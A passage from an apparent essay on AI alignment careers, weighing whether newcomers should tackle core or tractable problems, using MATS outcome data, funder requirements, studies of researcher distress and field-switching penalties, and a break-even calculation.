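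| Cohort | Survey respondents | Published since MATS | Received funding since MATS | Work at an AI safety organisation | Fellows in tracker | Published, by tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 70% | 90% | 90% | – | – |
| 5.0 | 6 | 100% | 83% | 83% | 26 | 54% |
| 5.1 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25 | 76% |
| 6.0 | 11 | 64% | 45% | 100% | 42 | 62% |
| 6.1 | 12 | 83% | 83% | 100% | 33 | 94% |
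| 7.0 | 10 | 70% | 30% | 100% | 27 | 70% |
| 7.1 | 20 | 75% | 30% | 90% | 46 | 80% |
| 8.0 | 15 | 40% | 20% | 100% | 21 | 48% |
| 8.1 | 18 | 33% | 22% | 94% | 75 | 63% |
| 9.0 | – | – | – | – | 87 | 14% |

The samples are tiny, and alumni chose whether to answer, so successful ones are probably over-represented. In cohort 5.0, for example, all six respondents had published, but the tracker shows publications for only 14 of the 26 fellows. Recent cohorts have also had less time to publish. When MATS analysed the tracker, fellows from 9.0 had had about six months, compared with about two years for those from 6.0, so the 14% isn't evidence of a decline.

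The employment figures are less reliable than the publication figures. Another column shows between 50% and 100% of each cohort working at a frontier AI company. The two columns imply that 101 of the 106 respondents work at a safety organisation and 86 at a frontier company, so at least 81 must be counted as both. Perhaps safety teams inside large companies are counted under both headings. But the analysis's written conclusions give a different figure for safety organisations, with 50–80% or more of respondents working at one.

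These tables belong to a set of 31 analyses that MATS (2026) compiled in May from its internal records to improve how it selects fellows. The analyses are unsigned, and their text does not always match their numbers. The most relevant mismatch is about what alumni gained. In the survey's table, 32 people credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Yet according to the conclusions below the table, alumni named skills less often than networks and credentials, and MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* repeats the claim.

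Skills were the most common single answer. The written conclusion is right only if the résumé, connections and references count as one category, with 75 mentions in total. Skills also ranked ahead of credentials in an earlier MATS survey of 72 alumni, from 2024. In that survey, 49% said the programme had improved their skills in a way that helped with job applications, and 38% said it had given them credentials that others could recognise. Fellows evidently get both, but a newcomer with no result to show gets fewer credentials.

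These figures don't distinguish people who worked on core problems from people who worked on tractable ones, so they can't confirm or refute Wentworth's story. To test it, we would need MATS to publish the same outcomes by type of project. The tracker found at least one publication for 203 of the 295 fellows in cohorts 5.0 to 8.1, or 69%, so a former fellow without a publication is competing mostly with people who have one.

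Output also helps people get into the next fellowship. About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 programme, which made about 120 offers. An analysis of earlier cohorts found that reviewers' scores for applicants' publication records were among the more consistent predictors of mentors' later ratings, and it recommends continuing to use them. Selection remains very uncertain, though. In three cohorts, all the information in the application explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings.

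### What fellowships and funders ask for

Fellowships advertise output because their own donors and applicants look for it. In its call for summer 2026, MATS told applicants that its fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37, meaning that 37 of the papers had at least 37 citations each. It also said that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. Anthropic's fellowship also aims for a public output. After years of this emphasis on output, it is unsurprising that AFFINE's participants kept pursuing it even though the organisers had told them not to.

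Large funders ask more formally for evidence that a team can deliver results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with a coalition of other funders. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asked whether a proposal was relevant, feasible and innovative, whether it would have "clear, tangible outputs", and whether the team had the record to deliver them. Applicants had to list up to five previous research outputs by themselves and their collaborators. They also needed the backing of an organisation, and the fund normally paid monthly in arrears, once the project had reported on its milestones. Deconfusion fits badly into such a schedule because nobody can predict when a question will become clear.

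But the Alignment Project did fund theory. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists topics roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The first round drew more than 800 applications, of which AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One grant went to economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could constrain AI systems. Another went to Stanford researchers working on a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. These are established academics, and newcomers can't currently apply anyway, since UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

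Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large philanthropic funder in AI safety, offered about $40 million for technical research in 21 areas in its *Request for Proposals* (2025). The funder starred its favourite areas and marked three where it would set a high bar: more transparent designs for AI models, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new plans for aligning superintelligent AI.

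Hardly any newcomer could meet Coefficient Giving's conditions for funding research on the nature of agency or new plans to align superintelligence. For agency research, which is close to agent foundations, it required "a strong track record of making progress in philosophically challenging domains". It warned that the topic's intellectual appeal had historically been out of proportion to its tractability. It also said it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from useless ones, and encouraged applicants with another option to take it. For new plans to align superintelligence, it required both a record of progress in a difficult field with little feedback and a strong case that the central problems were tractable.

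The same call welcomed other kinds of theory. One starred area was estimating how likely a model is to do something so rare that random sampling would never reveal it. Coefficient Giving called this a favourite topic for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds. It also invited theory on which solutions training tends to find, including whether models are likely to end up pretending to share their developers' aims. Theorists had to show that real neural networks did not routinely violate their claims, so they would get feedback on whether their theories held.

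That call closed in 2025, but Coefficient Giving still asks about past work. *Project Tailwind*, its current call for founders of ambitious safety initiatives, invites promising candidates to submit a proposal that should include their track record. Money is not the main constraint. The funder committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training in 2024 and has since increased its giving, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

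A beginner has a better chance with Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, a programme that accepts applications at any time and makes some small grants to individuals. It mainly pays for things like training, mentorship and career development rather than research. Someone who needs two more years of mathematics before attempting a core problem might fit, but probably not someone who wants to spend those two years working on the problem.

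For years, the obvious place to apply for this kind of funding was the Long-Term Future Fund, which also paid for Refine. According to EA Funds, the charity programme that housed it, the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. The fund has now closed. In *Closing the LTFF*, its departing head explained that he and his colleagues had other valuable work to do, and that many of the grants they were most excited about, such as grants to individuals, were legally awkward for the host charity.

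The old managers will direct up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding round open to individuals. Its organisers expect to distribute $15 million to $25 million in the first round and to hold another about every three months.

EA Funds has replaced the old fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which says openly that it expects most of its grants to return little or nothing and hopes a few large successes will make up for the rest. Individuals can apply, and grants will typically be below $150,000. This tolerance for failure suits work on core problems, but the fund started with only about $1 million, enough for some 23 grants of the old fund's average size, and its managers are most interested in helping new organisations get started.

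In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Benson-Tilsen writes that the most important problems tend to be illegible, so people who work on them are less likely to get funding, research positions, mentorship or collaborators. Coefficient Giving's admission that it may be unable to judge proposals for such work is good evidence that illegibility makes support harder to get. It is weaker evidence that the neglected problems are the most important ones, since a funder will also have trouble judging a confused proposal on a trivial problem.

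Judging by the grants, a newcomer's lack of a track record may matter more to funders than the choice of theory. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a list of projects the British government research agency backs, includes Dovetail Research, the singular learning theory group Timaeus, and the learning-theoretic agenda of Vanessa Kosoy, a long-standing alignment theorist. A beginner could get some of this money, along with supervision, by joining a funded group.

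### Why funders insist on output

Funders have good reasons to ask for results, most obviously that they can't afford to pay everyone who might be strong. In the Bayes example, 986 juniors had produced nothing, and 95 of them were strong. A funder who wanted to keep those 95 would have to renew all 986, and about 90% of the money would go to ordinary researchers.

In the same example, a thousand people produce either 14 results on the core problem or 540 on the tractable one. If each person costs the same, a funder who chooses the core problem must believe that one core result is worth about 39 tractable ones. Wentworth would easily accept this, but a funder who thinks that tractable results lower the risk even slightly could reasonably refuse.

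Producing output also protects researchers from fooling themselves. The founder of Coordinal Research learned this while building a platform on which AI agents would carry out safety experiments. After leaving MATS in 2024, he spent well over a year on the project, with two successive co-founders and $125,000 from an investor. His standards were so high that he rarely thought anything was ready to show. When he finally gave the system to a friend, the friend couldn't work out how to use it, and the founder realised he was much further from a usable product than he had thought.

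Coefficient Giving turned down his request for $1 million, citing too little research experience. By then he had raised his system's average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month. He wrote that he should have worked toward results like this six to ten months earlier, because they give fast feedback and funders respond to them. His project was engineering and didn't involve a core problem, so a theorist might have found nothing comparable to measure, but could still have gotten feedback by showing a draft to a friend.

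Legible output can mislead too. Benson-Tilsen warns researchers to notice when they secretly hope an idea is good because it would bring them recognition, collaborators or money. Bob's toy results prove that he has been working and can finish things, but not that the work matters. A funder who counts papers will probably still find them as encouraging as Bob does.

### Longer grants and better evidence

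Funders could make fewer renewal decisions. If they made two in the same period instead of four, at the same renewal rates, 9 of the 100 people on core problems would remain instead of 1, along with 64 of those on tractable problems. However, funders would take twice as long to stop paying for work that is making no progress.

Some longer funding exists. The foundation Schmidt Sciences offered individuals and teams one to three years of support in its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. MATS says that about three-quarters of its fellows go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months. In the table, the cohorts that end in ".1" appear to be the extensions, and 75% of their fellows had published, compared with 59% for the shorter programmes from 5.0 to 8.0. The extra time seems to help fellows finish their work, though stronger fellows may also be more likely to extend.

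A grant's size matters as well as its length. The founder of Coordinal Research thought that a grant too small for the work could do more harm than good, because it keeps someone going without letting them succeed. He wanted at least six to twelve months at a stretch without thinking about fundraising. Coefficient Giving offered to consider grants of three or six months for people with a strong record to develop full proposals for new plans to align superintelligence. A newcomer could use a similar grant to look for an approach, and the funder would lose little if the newcomer found none.

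Another remedy is to rely less on papers. MATS's interviewees suggested that every fellow should leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste (the ability to pick promising directions), speed, communication and independence. This could help fellows who didn't solve their research problem. However, MATS found that the separate scores in its existing mentor ratings mostly rose and fell together, and a single factor explained 60–70% of the variation. Mentors seem to base every score on one overall impression. An employer would learn whether the mentor thought highly of the fellow, but perhaps not whether the fellow could work independently or was merely quick.

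A mentor could avoid some of this by describing specific episodes, such as the week the fellow found a flaw in a definition everyone else had accepted. Employers can also assess candidates directly. Some of the people MATS interviewed proposed four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people as a normal fellowship but would produce less research. A trial would give someone with no track record a chance to show what they can do, though only on the kind of problem the employer works on.

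MATS could also judge would-be Connectors differently from other fellows. Yams and colleagues argued that putting too much weight on these fellows' short-term output harms their development, and that MATS should be more like a residency than a boot camp for them. They still recommended favouring Iterators in selection, because Iterators were easier to identify, train and place in jobs.

Newcomers can write up their failed attempts without waiting for anyone. In the Bayes example, the employer learned only that 986 people had no result. If each of them had written five pages on what they tried, why it seemed promising and exactly where it failed, a competent reader could begin to tell the 95 from the rest, and other researchers could avoid repeating the attempt. Write-ups take time, and they help only if someone competent reads them, which is less likely when few people understand the problem.

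A junior researcher's output need not be a conference paper. In MATS's 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, and the most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum. The Alignment Project accepted preprints among an applicant's previous outputs, so an applicant could have listed a careful account of a failed approach.

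## Discouragement, despair and leaving the field

A year without results can make a newcomer want to quit, whatever funders and employers think of them. People usually call this discouragement or burnout, but it can involve three different beliefs: doubt about one's own ability ("I'm not good enough to do this"), hopelessness about the problem ("Nobody can do this"), and fear about humanity's future ("We may all die because nobody did it").

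A researcher can hold any one of these beliefs without the others. Someone may think alignment is solvable, but only by people cleverer than they are. A confident mathematician may decide that a problem is impossible without being worried, because they expect another approach to keep AI safe. Many people who have never tried research are afraid of AI. Steering a newcomer toward a core problem can encourage all three beliefs, but in different ways.

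### Doubting oneself

People who fail repeatedly tend to blame themselves, but on a core problem this is mostly bad reasoning. In the invented example of 1,000 juniors, a failed year barely lowered the chance that someone was a strong researcher. If the odds of success stayed the same each year, even five failed years would lower that chance only from 10% to about 8.3%.

But if five years of work gives a person almost no evidence against their ability, it gives them almost none for it either. Someone working on a tractable problem gets an occasional result that shows they can do research, while someone working on a core problem may have little to go on except their mentor's reactions.

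Kwa told Bird Concept and colleagues that Soares would state a far from obvious claim about alignment as though it were self-evident, and not really explain it. Soares once used a chess analogy to explain that training might fail to give an AI the property its designers wanted. He said that someone could train Kwa to predict the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves, and Kwa still wouldn't be able to beat grandmasters. Kwa found the analogy unhelpful. A beginner who can't follow an explanation like this may not know whether to blame the explanation or themselves.

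Soares's visible distress when people misunderstood him made this worse. Kwa expected that if he raised all his disagreements, Soares would stop talking to him "out of despair". Keeping quiet preserved the relationship but deprived the group of some of the little feedback it had. Newcomers may also take a mentor's sadness as a sign that the situation is hopeless, so one bad meeting can make them doubt both themselves and whether the problem can be solved.

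Other people described similar conversations in *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience* (2023). A researcher who writes as TurnTrout said that one talk with Soares had "punctured my excitement for doing alignment theory". Soares later said he regretted this, and regretted not describing his style beforehand. A former office contractor also complained of angry outbursts from Soares, who replied that the descriptions sounded accurate but lacked context, and that he had become a little better at avoiding such incidents.

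The contractor ordered lunches and did no research, so that account is evidence about Soares's manner and not about the effects of hard problems. A harsh mentor can discourage people in any field, but the damage is probably greater on a core problem, because a newcomer has few ways besides the mentor's opinion to find out whether their work is any good.

### Losing hope in the problem

Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks, such as human extinction. They told her that some clients become hopeless when they realise the problem is harder than they thought. A mentor who sends newcomers straight to the hardest part makes them realise this sooner.

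Benson-Tilsen's exercise of inventing proposals and finding out why they fail could have the same effect, since a beginner sees every plan fail. Kwa came away from MIRI with a long list of things that could go wrong if an AI examines its own thinking. Parts of the AI might take over the whole. It might rewrite its concepts in a more efficient form, or invent a new branch of moral philosophy that changes its priorities. He thought the full problem was out of reach for now, but he didn't conclude that alignment was doomed, because experiments might later show that self-examination takes a more manageable form.

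Newcomers can also pick up pessimism from colleagues. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (2024) found that alignment researchers generally did not believe current research was on track to solve alignment. When Soares handed over leadership of MIRI, he wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had not seen many hopeful paths, although this had changed somewhat as public awareness of AI grew. The six junior researchers were therefore working under a leader who had little hope himself.

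Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, told Rodriguez that depression tends to set in when a person feels there is nothing of value left to do. He compared it to being stuck in a collapsed cave with enough food and water but no reason to get up. He acknowledged that not everyone accepts this account. But he pointed out that in behavioural activation, one of the most effective treatments, people choose small things they used to enjoy, predict how much they will enjoy each one, and then do it. They usually enjoy it more than they predicted, and the treatment doesn't require them to settle whether life has meaning.

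If he is right, a problem without a first step is especially hard on morale, because someone who joins the effort to solve alignment but can't find anything to try still worries about it and doesn't get the relief of doing something about it.

### When all other work seems worthless

A discouraged newcomer could work on something else, but may have absorbed the belief that nothing else matters. Barnett felt that almost everyone else was working within a confused picture that couldn't capture the important parts of the problem. If Soares was right, he thought, work like theirs might be almost the only technical research that helped. To someone who believes this, moving to a tractable project means giving up the only work that might save people for work that is pointless. That can feel like a betrayal, and guilt may keep them on a failing project long after they have lost interest in it.

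Kwa's beliefs made it easier for him to leave. He guessed that alignment could succeed without theory getting far ahead of what people know about machine learning. He was also excited by recent work on controlling AI models and understanding their inner workings, so he had other research to move to. Barnett was considering work in communication and politics, which he could value even if he accepted all of MIRI's views on technical research.

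When a project fails, a researcher can ordinarily take comfort in knowing there are other good ones. A mentee loses that comfort if they accept their mentor's view that most other research is useless, though the mentor may well be right. It would help if the mentor said which other work they respect and why.

### Carrying the future of humanity

People can fear for humanity whatever they work on, but being told that only a handful of people are working on the decisive problem also makes them feel personally responsible. Rodriguez said that some of her own guilt about resting came from feeling that she might be one of the few people who could make a difference. She worried that encouraging people to be ambitious, as her own organisation does, creates expectations that make them feel guilty. A respondent to a survey by Greenberg's team said that "no amount of work registers as enough" because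 the need is effectively unlimited.

Greenberg compared working out of fear to an athlete training at full effort every day and getting injured. Fear prepares people for a short burst of action, but over months or years it wears them out. Research on a core problem may take years, so fear is a particularly poor motivation for it.

Secrecy can also make researchers afraid of causing harm. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described this in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning). She recalled that MIRI told researchers not to ask what their colleagues were working on. People also tried to persuade her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. She spent months worrying that ordinary acts like writing a blog post could do terrible damage.

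Taylor later went through a serious crisis, which she linked partly to this environment. She also described other causes, and warned that similar cases in the same social circle were hard to attribute to the organisations themselves. The difficulty of the research doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since she found it great fun, at least for a time, and considers some of it among her best work.

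Fear, self-doubt and hopelessness can reinforce one another. A frightened newcomer works through the weekend, thinks less clearly, and gets stuck. They take this as proof that they lack ability, so they stop asking questions that might expose them, and without answers they stay stuck longer. Eventually the problem looks impossible, which makes the future more frightening. Someone working alone has nobody to tell them that being stuck is normal, and if their stipend runs out in ten weeks, they also worry about rent.

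However, hopelessness about a problem can also reduce self-doubt, because a person who decides that nobody could have solved it no longer has to blame themselves for failing. That belief may be a relief even if it's wrong. A mentor should be careful about arguing a discouraged mentee out of it, because the mentee may take the argument to mean that they should have solved the problem.

### What surveys have measured

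The largest relevant studies are of doctoral students, who also spend years on uncertain research and depend heavily on one supervisor. *Work organization and mental health problems in PhD students* (Levecque et al., 2017) surveyed 3,659 of them in Flanders using a standard screening questionnaire. About 32% reported enough symptoms to be at risk of a common psychiatric disorder, more than twice the rate among highly educated people in the general population. The risk was lower for students with inspiring supervisors and higher for those with heavy demands or little control over their work. These are correlations, and unhappy students may judge their supervisors more harshly.

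*Evidence for a mental health crisis in graduate education* (Evans et al., 2018) found even more distress. Of 2,279 graduate students, most of them doctoral, 41% had moderate to severe anxiety and 39% had moderate to severe depression on standard scales. But the researchers recruited through social media and email, and struggling students may have been more likely to respond. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation among Ph.D. students* (Satinsky et al., 2021) combined 16 studies and found clinically significant symptoms of depression in about 24% of students, so 39% is probably too high for doctoral students in general.

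These studies show that junior research is often distressing, which is a reason to doubt that core problems cause all the distress among people who work on them. None of the studies compared students working on hard problems with students working on easy ones.

Greenberg's survey is closer to the subject but much smaller. According to Rodriguez (2026), it covered about 80 people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other causes they consider important. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. The items closest to the three kinds of discouragement were impostor syndrome (reported by 60%), hopelessness or depression (29%), and fear of death, their own or other people's (22%).

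The match is rough because the question about hopelessness didn't separate despair about the problem from depression, and some of the 54% who reported anxiety or worry about their work were presumably afraid for humanity. Still, self-doubt was about twice as common as hopelessness, although discussions of morale in AI safety often focus on doom.

The most common complaint was trouble switching off from work, at 68%, and 59% reported some experience of burnout. Few people appeared to have a clinical disorder, but 52% said these difficulties hurt their productivity at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The figures don't show how many left. With 80 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. This sample was probably not random, and the published figures don't separate people working on core problems from other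 respondents.

People in the field report that distress is common, but give no rates. In *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, someone who spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation, where people from many AI safety organisations work, reports seeing a fair amount of burnout. In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, a psychotherapist who treats people in the field describes patterns of distress other than the expectation of doom, but a therapist mostly meets people who have already sought help.

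Other evidence is more positive. Gillen learned more at MIRI than in any other part of his life, and AFFINE's participants rated the seminar's effect on their mental state at 8.1 out of 10. A few people in Greenberg's survey complained that it didn't let them answer that their work had improved their mental health. Some said that starting to do something, however small, was easier to bear than waiting in dread.

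AFFINE's participants had free food and lodging, thirty people to talk to, and organisers who didn't want papers from them. They were also there for only a month, which may have been too short for discouragement to develop. Their good experience suggests that working on a core problem need not make people miserable, and that money, company and the pressure to produce may matter as much as difficulty.

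### Warning people and letting them leave

In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Benson-Tilsen says he expects anyone who works on the hard parts to make some sacrifices. But he thinks people often make needless ones because they believe that doing good has to hurt, when they could have been happier and got more done. He advises researchers not to commit to more sacrifice than they have to, and to keep "lines of retreat" wherever feasible.

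He also hopes that knowing the price in advance will help people feel less bad about refusing to pay some or all of it. He would much rather people admitted "I don't want to pay that really high price" than pretended that an easier job addresses the hard parts, partly because pretending misleads others about which problems people are working on. Some people may not be suited to the research, and he says that's fine.

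An honest warning would therefore cover the likely lack of results, the effect on later job applications, and what the mentor is like to work with. The former MIRI contractor wanted such a warning more than any change in Soares's behaviour, and would have preferred to know enough to turn the job down. Kwa advised people in his position to start with a better understanding of Soares's views than he had.

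But warnings have limits. In *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience*, TurnTrout pointed out that many people are bad at backing out once a conversation starts to hurt, and may stay because they have already put up with so much. The same is probably true of a year of research. A mentor and mentee could agree on a date when the mentee will leave unless both want to continue, so that leaving doesn't require admitting failure. Moving to quarter time gave Kwa a gentler way out, with months to look for other work without abandoning his colleagues.

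Different kinds of discouragement also call for different help. Evidence helps with self-doubt, because a newcomer can learn how little a failed year on a core problem reveals about their ability. Greenberg thinks asking people to weigh the evidence is unhelpful when they fear extinction, since they have usually thought about it a great deal and still believe the danger is real. He prefers to use a question from the psychiatrist David Burns and ask where they would set their fear if they had a dial for it. Rodriguez said she would turn hers far down, though not to zero.

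Greenberg tells people who have lost hope that anyone certain of doom is overconfident. Rodriguez tries to concentrate on the possible futures in which her efforts could matter, and to let go of the rest. This is a good reason to keep working, but it doesn't show that the work has to be on a core problem. By the same reasoning, a newcomer who can do more good in those futures with a different project should switch.

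The hardest safeguard to provide may be a respectable route back to other work. Benson-Tilsen gives people permission to leave, but he also writes that most people don't do real alignment research, which makes the alternatives sound disgraceful. In the discussion below his essay, however, he says that research that makes the risks of AI clear to others is arguably more important at present than alignment research, because it helps slow the development of more capable AI. A discouraged newcomer who has heard only the first opinion may think there is nothing worthwhile to go back to.

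## Whether a tractable project is the better training

A mentor can think that the core problem matters most and still tell a beginner to start somewhere else. Many successful scientists would have the beginner finish something easier first, then take on the hard problem with more skill, a few publications and a better idea of their own strengths. This plan works only if the easier project teaches something the hard problem requires, and if the beginner eventually comes back to that problem.

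### The case for starting with something easier

The biologist Uri Alon (2009), in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, ranks research problems by feasibility and interest. Feasibility is how long a project should take given the researchers' skills and equipment, and interest is how much the result would add to knowledge. Researchers can discard any problem that is both less feasible and less interesting than another. The remaining problems range from easy and modest to hard and important, and Alon thinks scientists should move from the easier ones toward the harder ones as their careers advance.

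Alon recommends an easy first problem for a new graduate student, because quick success builds confidence, and a more interesting one after that. Postdocs have little time, so they need problems that are both feasible and interesting. He leaves the grand challenges to people starting their own labs, who will spend at least ten years on a field, and he wants even those challenges to divide into many smaller projects. A mentor who sends a newcomer straight to the hardest alignment problems is assigning work suited to a lab head, but the newcomer has neither ten years to spend on it nor students to help.

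In *On requests for career advice*, the mathematician Terence Tao warns young mathematicians against becoming obsessed with a single big problem and neglecting their lesser results in the hope that one triumph will make up for everything else. He grants that people have solved several major problems this way, but writes that it has worked out well only for mathematicians who already had a record of significant papers in the area and a secure job. Hardly any newcomer to alignment has either. Tao advises anyone without both, whose ideas are still speculative, to spend most of their time on more feasible work and tinker with the big problem occasionally.

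Tao thinks that easier work gives researchers what they need for the hard problem. Mathematicians almost never solve a famous problem without first spending a long time on simpler versions, where they learn which techniques work and which approaches are hopeless. Computer scientists do something similar with P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. They have proved that whole classes of argument cannot settle it, so they often work on related questions they expect to have to answer first.

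Tao allows that a big problem is occasionally solved quickly because the right people with the right tools had never looked at it. He thinks this rarely happens to problems that many people have studied intensively, but few people have studied the core of alignment. So his warning may apply less strongly here than in mathematics, at least to a newcomer with an untried tool, though the MIRI group had no such tool.

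Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who was also a mentor at AFFINE, gives newcomers similar advice in *AGI safety career advice*. He tells them to look for fast feedback, such as by replicating papers and then trying to extend the results. He meets many junior researchers who want to do conceptual research, and writes that they should assume it is useless until somebody turns it into code or theorems, and that they will have to do this themselves. He makes an exception for research on how AI might cause a catastrophe, but he would leave thinking about solutions mainly at a high level to senior researchers, whose intuitions come from hands-on work.

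Ngo also treats a concrete project as a test of fit. He believes the difference between a great fit and a mediocre one usually matters more than which AI safety job a person takes. People find their fit by trying something and seeing how quickly they make progress. With experience, some start to feel frustrated that everyone else is missing the point, which can be a sign of what they are unusually good at. Ngo felt this about the question of what the best argument is for expecting advanced AI to be misaligned, so the strength a person discovers may be conceptual.

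But a project tests only the abilities it uses. Someone who is slow at debugging a training run may be excellent at finding counterexamples, and would never learn this from experiments alone. A newcomer who wants to know whether they could work on the hardest problems should make at least one of their early projects a small proof or definition.

Finished work also makes it easier to take risks later. According to Tao, a promise to solve a famous problem does not impress grant reviewers unless the applicant has a proven record and a coherent plan, for example with easier unsolved problems as milestones. He also advises against announcing work on a well-known problem before having a feasible plan, because the announcement makes it harder to give up gracefully. A fellow whose mentor assigns the core problem has in effect announced it on the first day.

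All this advice comes from people who succeeded, and none of them compared beginners who started on easy problems with beginners who started on hard ones. Alon also has a different goal from the mentors who favour the core problems. He wants a lab to develop its students as scientists and as human beings, and he has no deadline. A newcomer who followed his sequence from first problem to first lab could easily need ten years, which is too slow for anyone who expects dangerous AI in five.

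### What the beginner may lose

The obvious danger of starting with a tractable project is that the researcher never returns to the hardest problems. A first success brings follow-up questions, collaborators and perhaps a job, all on the same subject. This can happen without anyone deciding to abandon the hardest problems, because the researcher always has something more promising to do.

A project also teaches assumptions. Someone who spends two years building benchmarks for measurement tampering gets used to having the correct answers in a file. When they return to the vault problem, they may see it as a benchmark with missing labels and look for a way to get them, even though the original difficulty was that nobody could supply them. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Benson-Tilsen advises researchers to investigate key questions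 "early and often", arguing that they miss a whole area of ideas for as long as a key assumption stays wrong.

His most specific objection is to beginners working on components. He would have them build and break complete proposals, because otherwise they "won't learn about shell games". In the street con, a pea seems to be under one of three shells, and the operator moves it whenever a player is about to find it. A difficulty in research can move between parts of a proposal in the same way.

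Suppose one team builds a detector that catches tampered footage, as long as it can learn from plenty of genuine footage. A second team has an AI assistant pick out the genuine footage. A third team makes sure the assistant is honest by running the detector on its reports. Each team meets its goal and publishes a sound paper. But the detector and the assistant each rely on the other, so nobody has established whether the diamond shown in the footage is really there. A newcomer on any of these teams could do excellent work for years and have no reason to notice this circularity.

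This is a good reason to look at the whole problem early, but doing so need not take long. Breaking the five proposals Benson-Tilsen recommends might take a few weeks. A newcomer who has done this can then work on the detector, knowing which difficulty it leaves for others to solve.

Wentworth questions whether work in machine learning teaches the right skills at all. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he writes that almost no other technical doctorate, including one in machine learning, gives people general technical skill comparable to that from a physics doctorate. Ngo seems to take the opposite view. He thinks people from physics and mathematics overestimate how much theory they need. In his view, anyone with first-year university mathematics can start deep learning research and learn the rest along the way, though coding matters more.

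Ngo and Wentworth are talking about different work. In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo says alignment theory requires exceptional mathematical skill, a deep understanding of machine learning theory and good philosophical intuitions. That is at least as demanding as Wentworth's standard of a physics postdoc. Ngo still thinks the theory is worth pursuing, since even partial success could matter a great deal. Both would therefore expect a theorist to have more skill than a few successful experiments can teach.

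### What happens to researchers who change field

Starting with an easier subject and switching later makes sense only if the switch doesn't set the researcher back much. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (*Nature*, 2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues measured this setback across science. For millions of papers, they compared the journals each paper cited with those its author had cited in earlier work, then checked whether the paper was among the most-cited 5% in its field and year. About 7.4% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were, compared with about 2.2% of the most distant ones. They found a similar penalty for patents, and it has grown over the past five decades.

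In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a report on the working paper, the referee praised the data but thought the researchers had not sufficiently explored the benefits of pivoting. The referee also suggested other explanations for the pattern, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. An unfamiliar idea may take longer to collect citations.

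The penalty might also be smaller for beginners, who have less to lose. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) examined 171,347 doctoral applications to a large public research university between 2013 and 2023. More than a third of the applicants wanted to move to a new subject. Xiang and colleagues measured the distance of each move by comparing the text of publications in the two fields.

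Changing field early did students modest harm and had no visible benefit for them. With grades, test scores and other characteristics held equal, an average-sized move lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15%. A grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale had about the same effect. Among students who enrolled, the average mover was about 11% less likely to graduate at any given time. Movers published about as much as other students, collected about as many citations, and were no more likely to be among the top performers.

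A recommendation letter from someone in the new field appeared to remove about three-quarters of the admission penalty, although the effect was not statistically significant on the main measure. If the effect also holds in alignment, a newcomer who plans to return to the core should stay in touch with someone who works on it.

*Become a better you* (2021) supports the opposite conclusion. It compared scientists' early and late papers and found that those who had moved further from their original subject were more likely to have increased their citation impact. But only people who kept publishing have late papers, so the sample excludes anyone whose move went badly enough to end their career.

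None of these studies covers alignment, and citations are a poor measure of progress on a core problem. If the penalty applies to alignment, it would affect almost everyone in this debate, including researchers who train on language models and then move to agent foundations, those who start with agent foundations and give up, and the physicists whom Wentworth wants to recruit. Since the penalty is larger for longer moves, a newcomer who hopes to work on the core would do better to pick a training project close to it.

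### A break-even calculation

Suppose a newcomer has T years before any solution would come too late. If they start on the core at once, they have a small chance, a, of an important result each year, so their overall chance is about a × T. If they train first, they spend s years on tractable work and return to the core with probability r. Their yearly chance is then b, and they have T − s years left. Training first gives the better chance of an important result on the core if

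r × b × (T − s) > a × T.

Rearranging this shows that the training must improve the newcomer's yearly chance enough to make b/a greater than T / (r × (T − s)).

| Years left (T) | Years of training (s) | b/a needed if return is certain | b/a needed if half return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.11 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

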